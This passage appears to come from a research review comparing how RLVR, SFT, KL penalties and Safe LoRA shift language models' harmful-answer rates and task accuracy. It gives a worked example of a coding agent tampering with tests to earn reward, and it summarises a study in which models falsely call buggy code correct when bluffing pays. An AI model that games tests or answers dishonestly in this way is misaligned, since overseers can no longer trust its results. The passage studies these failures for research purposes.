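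$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

The paper presents the right-hand side as an upper bound on the size of the drift, but the proof shows the two sides are equal. If a path's success is independent of its safety, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same for any $\beta$.

The result is very different when unsafe behaviour earns reward. Suppose a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests. The anchor writes an honest solution 99% of the time, and half of these pass. The other 1% of the time, it tampers with the tests and always passes. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are $e^5 = 148$ for honesty and $e^{10} = 22{,}026$ for tampering. The best policy tampers 60% of the time, so safe conduct falls from 99% to 40%.

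For such cases, Cho and colleagues prove a fallback limit: safety changes by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence from the anchor. In the example this limit is 5.9, which is uninformative because safety is a probability and can't change by more than 1. Multiplying the limit by the standard deviation of safety under the anchor, about 0.1 here, gives a valid and much tighter limit of 0.59, which equals the actual drop.

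A more basic gap is that the formula only compares answers to the same prompt. Almost every answer to a mathematics problem is safe, so the covariance is close to zero whatever the training does. But mathematics training can weaken refusals of harmful requests, which are not in the training data, because both kinds of prompt share weights. The formula leaves out these shared weights. SFT on mathematics damages refusals even though it doesn't reward harmful answers either.

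### What the RLVR experiments found

Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models and two SFT models with their starting models on 1,418 harmful requests. On average, the share of answers that a classifier judged harmful fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 percentage points after SFT. The table gives the separate results, calculated from the published scores.

| Starting model | Before | Training | After |
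|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | RLVR, mathematics | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.8% | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.8% | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5% | RLVR, programming | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5% | RLVR, mathematics | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8% | RLVR, mathematics | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8% | SFT (OpenThinker) | 25.0% |
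| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8% | SFT (s1.1) | 44.1% |

The average improvement under RLVR comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most harmful requests before training. In the other four runs, harmful answers rose by an average of 2.4 points. The rise was largest in the 32-billion-parameter model, which is the biggest model in any of the studies discussed here. RLVR therefore made the aligned models slightly less safe, though it reduced their safety far less than SFT did.

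The SFT models also learned far more. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, RLVR raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 81.6% to 82.2%, while the two SFT versions reached 93.2% and 91.6%. On a harder contest, RLVR raised it from 13.3% to 16.7%, and the SFT versions reached 60.0% and 53.3%. A fair test would compare the methods at equal accuracy. But learning less can't fully explain why RLVR increased harmful answers less, because it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH500 while harmful answers rose by only 2.6 points.

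We also can't learn much about the anchor from these runs. In their own training, Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the largest. At 0.001, the best policy would multiply one path's likelihood relative to another's by 148 if the first path succeeded just half a percentage point more often. A penalty that weak restrains very little, so on-policy training probably deserves the credit.

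*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when a reward does favour bad behaviour. A model is asked whether a Python function is correct. If it says the function is buggy, it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program checks this. If it says the function is correct, it earns a reward $b$ without any check. On a buggy function, the false answer always earns $b$, while the honest answer earns $r$ only if the model finds a working counterexample, which it does with probability $p$. Bluffing therefore earns more on average whenever $pr/b$ is below 1.

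They trained models on this task, on logic puzzles with the same structure, and on school mathematics with a reward for "I don't know". Every run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended with honesty above 20%. On the harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, honest answers fell to between 4% and 15%, and after 160 steps they had recovered to at most 47%. Starting with a high $r$ and cutting it later kept the model at least 67% honest at the same ratio. Rewarding honest answers too much also backfired, since at a ratio of 3 two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A reward that a program computes can still favour dishonesty, because the program may check only some of the answers it rewards.

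### What protection costs on ordinary tasks

Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured how Safe LoRA, which corrects the weight update after training, affects task accuracy and safety. They tested several settings and reported the safest model and the most accurate one. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of 1,840 unsafe requests that drew harmful answers, both in per cent.

| Model and task | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
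|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 78.1 / 6.6 | 79.1 / 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 71.0 / 5.1 | 81.6 / 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

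On these tasks, plain LoRA changed the safety of the 8-billion-parameter models by less than 2 points and made Qwen3-4B much safer, so there was little damage to prevent. Protection lowered Llama's accuracy on mathematics by anywhere from less than a point to nearly 19 points, depending on the settings. On science, Safe LoRA left Qwen3-8B less accurate and less safe than plain LoRA did.

Safety scores this close together also depend on how they are measured. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B scored clearly safer than the starting model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a harmful request with a single letter, and the automatic judge labelled many of these answers unsafe.

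The trade-off between safety and task accuracy is much steeper when the training data include harmful examples. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on equal numbers of school mathematics and harmful examples after a round of safety training. Plain SFT raised accuracy from 17% to 63%, but harmful answers rose from 35% to 64%. Safe LoRA kept harmful answers at 36%, but accuracy was only 14%. Their own method also kept harmful answers at 36% and reached 27% accuracy.

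Their method limits how many safety examples may get much worse, because the average change can be small even when a few examples fail badly. Suppose a model gives the right refusal to each of 100 requests with probability 99%. If every refusal loses 0.1 nats of log probability, each probability falls to about 90%. If five refusals lose 2 nats each and the rest stay the same, the average drop is still 0.1 nats, but the probabilities of those five fall to about 13%.

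*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a fuller account of how a KL penalty affects task accuracy, though it tests the penalty against an unwanted trait, not in ordinary training. A Qwen model gave misaligned answers 29.6% of the time after plain SFT. A KL penalty of strength 1 lowered this to 20.1% and reduced task accuracy by 3.5 points, and a strength of 5 lowered it to 3.6% and reduced accuracy by 12.3 points. A penalty on the trait's own direction lowered it to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy, but it requires knowing which trait to block.

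In *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a KL penalty protects a model's other abilities during agent training. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 recordings of an agent fixing software. The table gives the number of problems solved and the forward KL per token from the starting model.

| Training | Software repair (of 89) | Science (of 198) | Tool use (of 200) | Programming (of 120) | KL |
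|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 | 0 |
| SFT | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 | 0.073 |
| SFT with a weak KL penalty | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 | 0.043 |
| SFT with a strong KL penalty | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 | 0.006 |
| PG-SFT | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 | 0.008 |

The weak penalty, with $\lambda = 0.1$, cut the drift by 41% but did not protect the other abilities any better overall. The strong penalty did, but the model did not improve at repairing software. PG-SFT, the paper's own method, varies the strength from one agent turn to the next. It shows the frozen starting model the action that the turn leads to and measures how much this hint raises the probability of the recorded text. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 without the hint and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 with it, their total shortfall from 1 drops from 1.0 to 0.6. The hint has removed 40% of the shortfall,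 so the training target gives 40% of the weight to the recorded tokens and 60% to the starting model's own predictions.

PG-SFT and the strong penalty kept the model about equally close to its starting point, but only PG-SFT matched plain SFT on the new task. Each row comes from one training run, so gaps of a few problems mean little, and none of the tests measured safety. On a second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, PG-SFT solved fewer repair problems than plain SFT (27 versus 31). However, that model solved 102 tool-use problems before training, 110 after PG-SFT, and only 48 after plain SFT.
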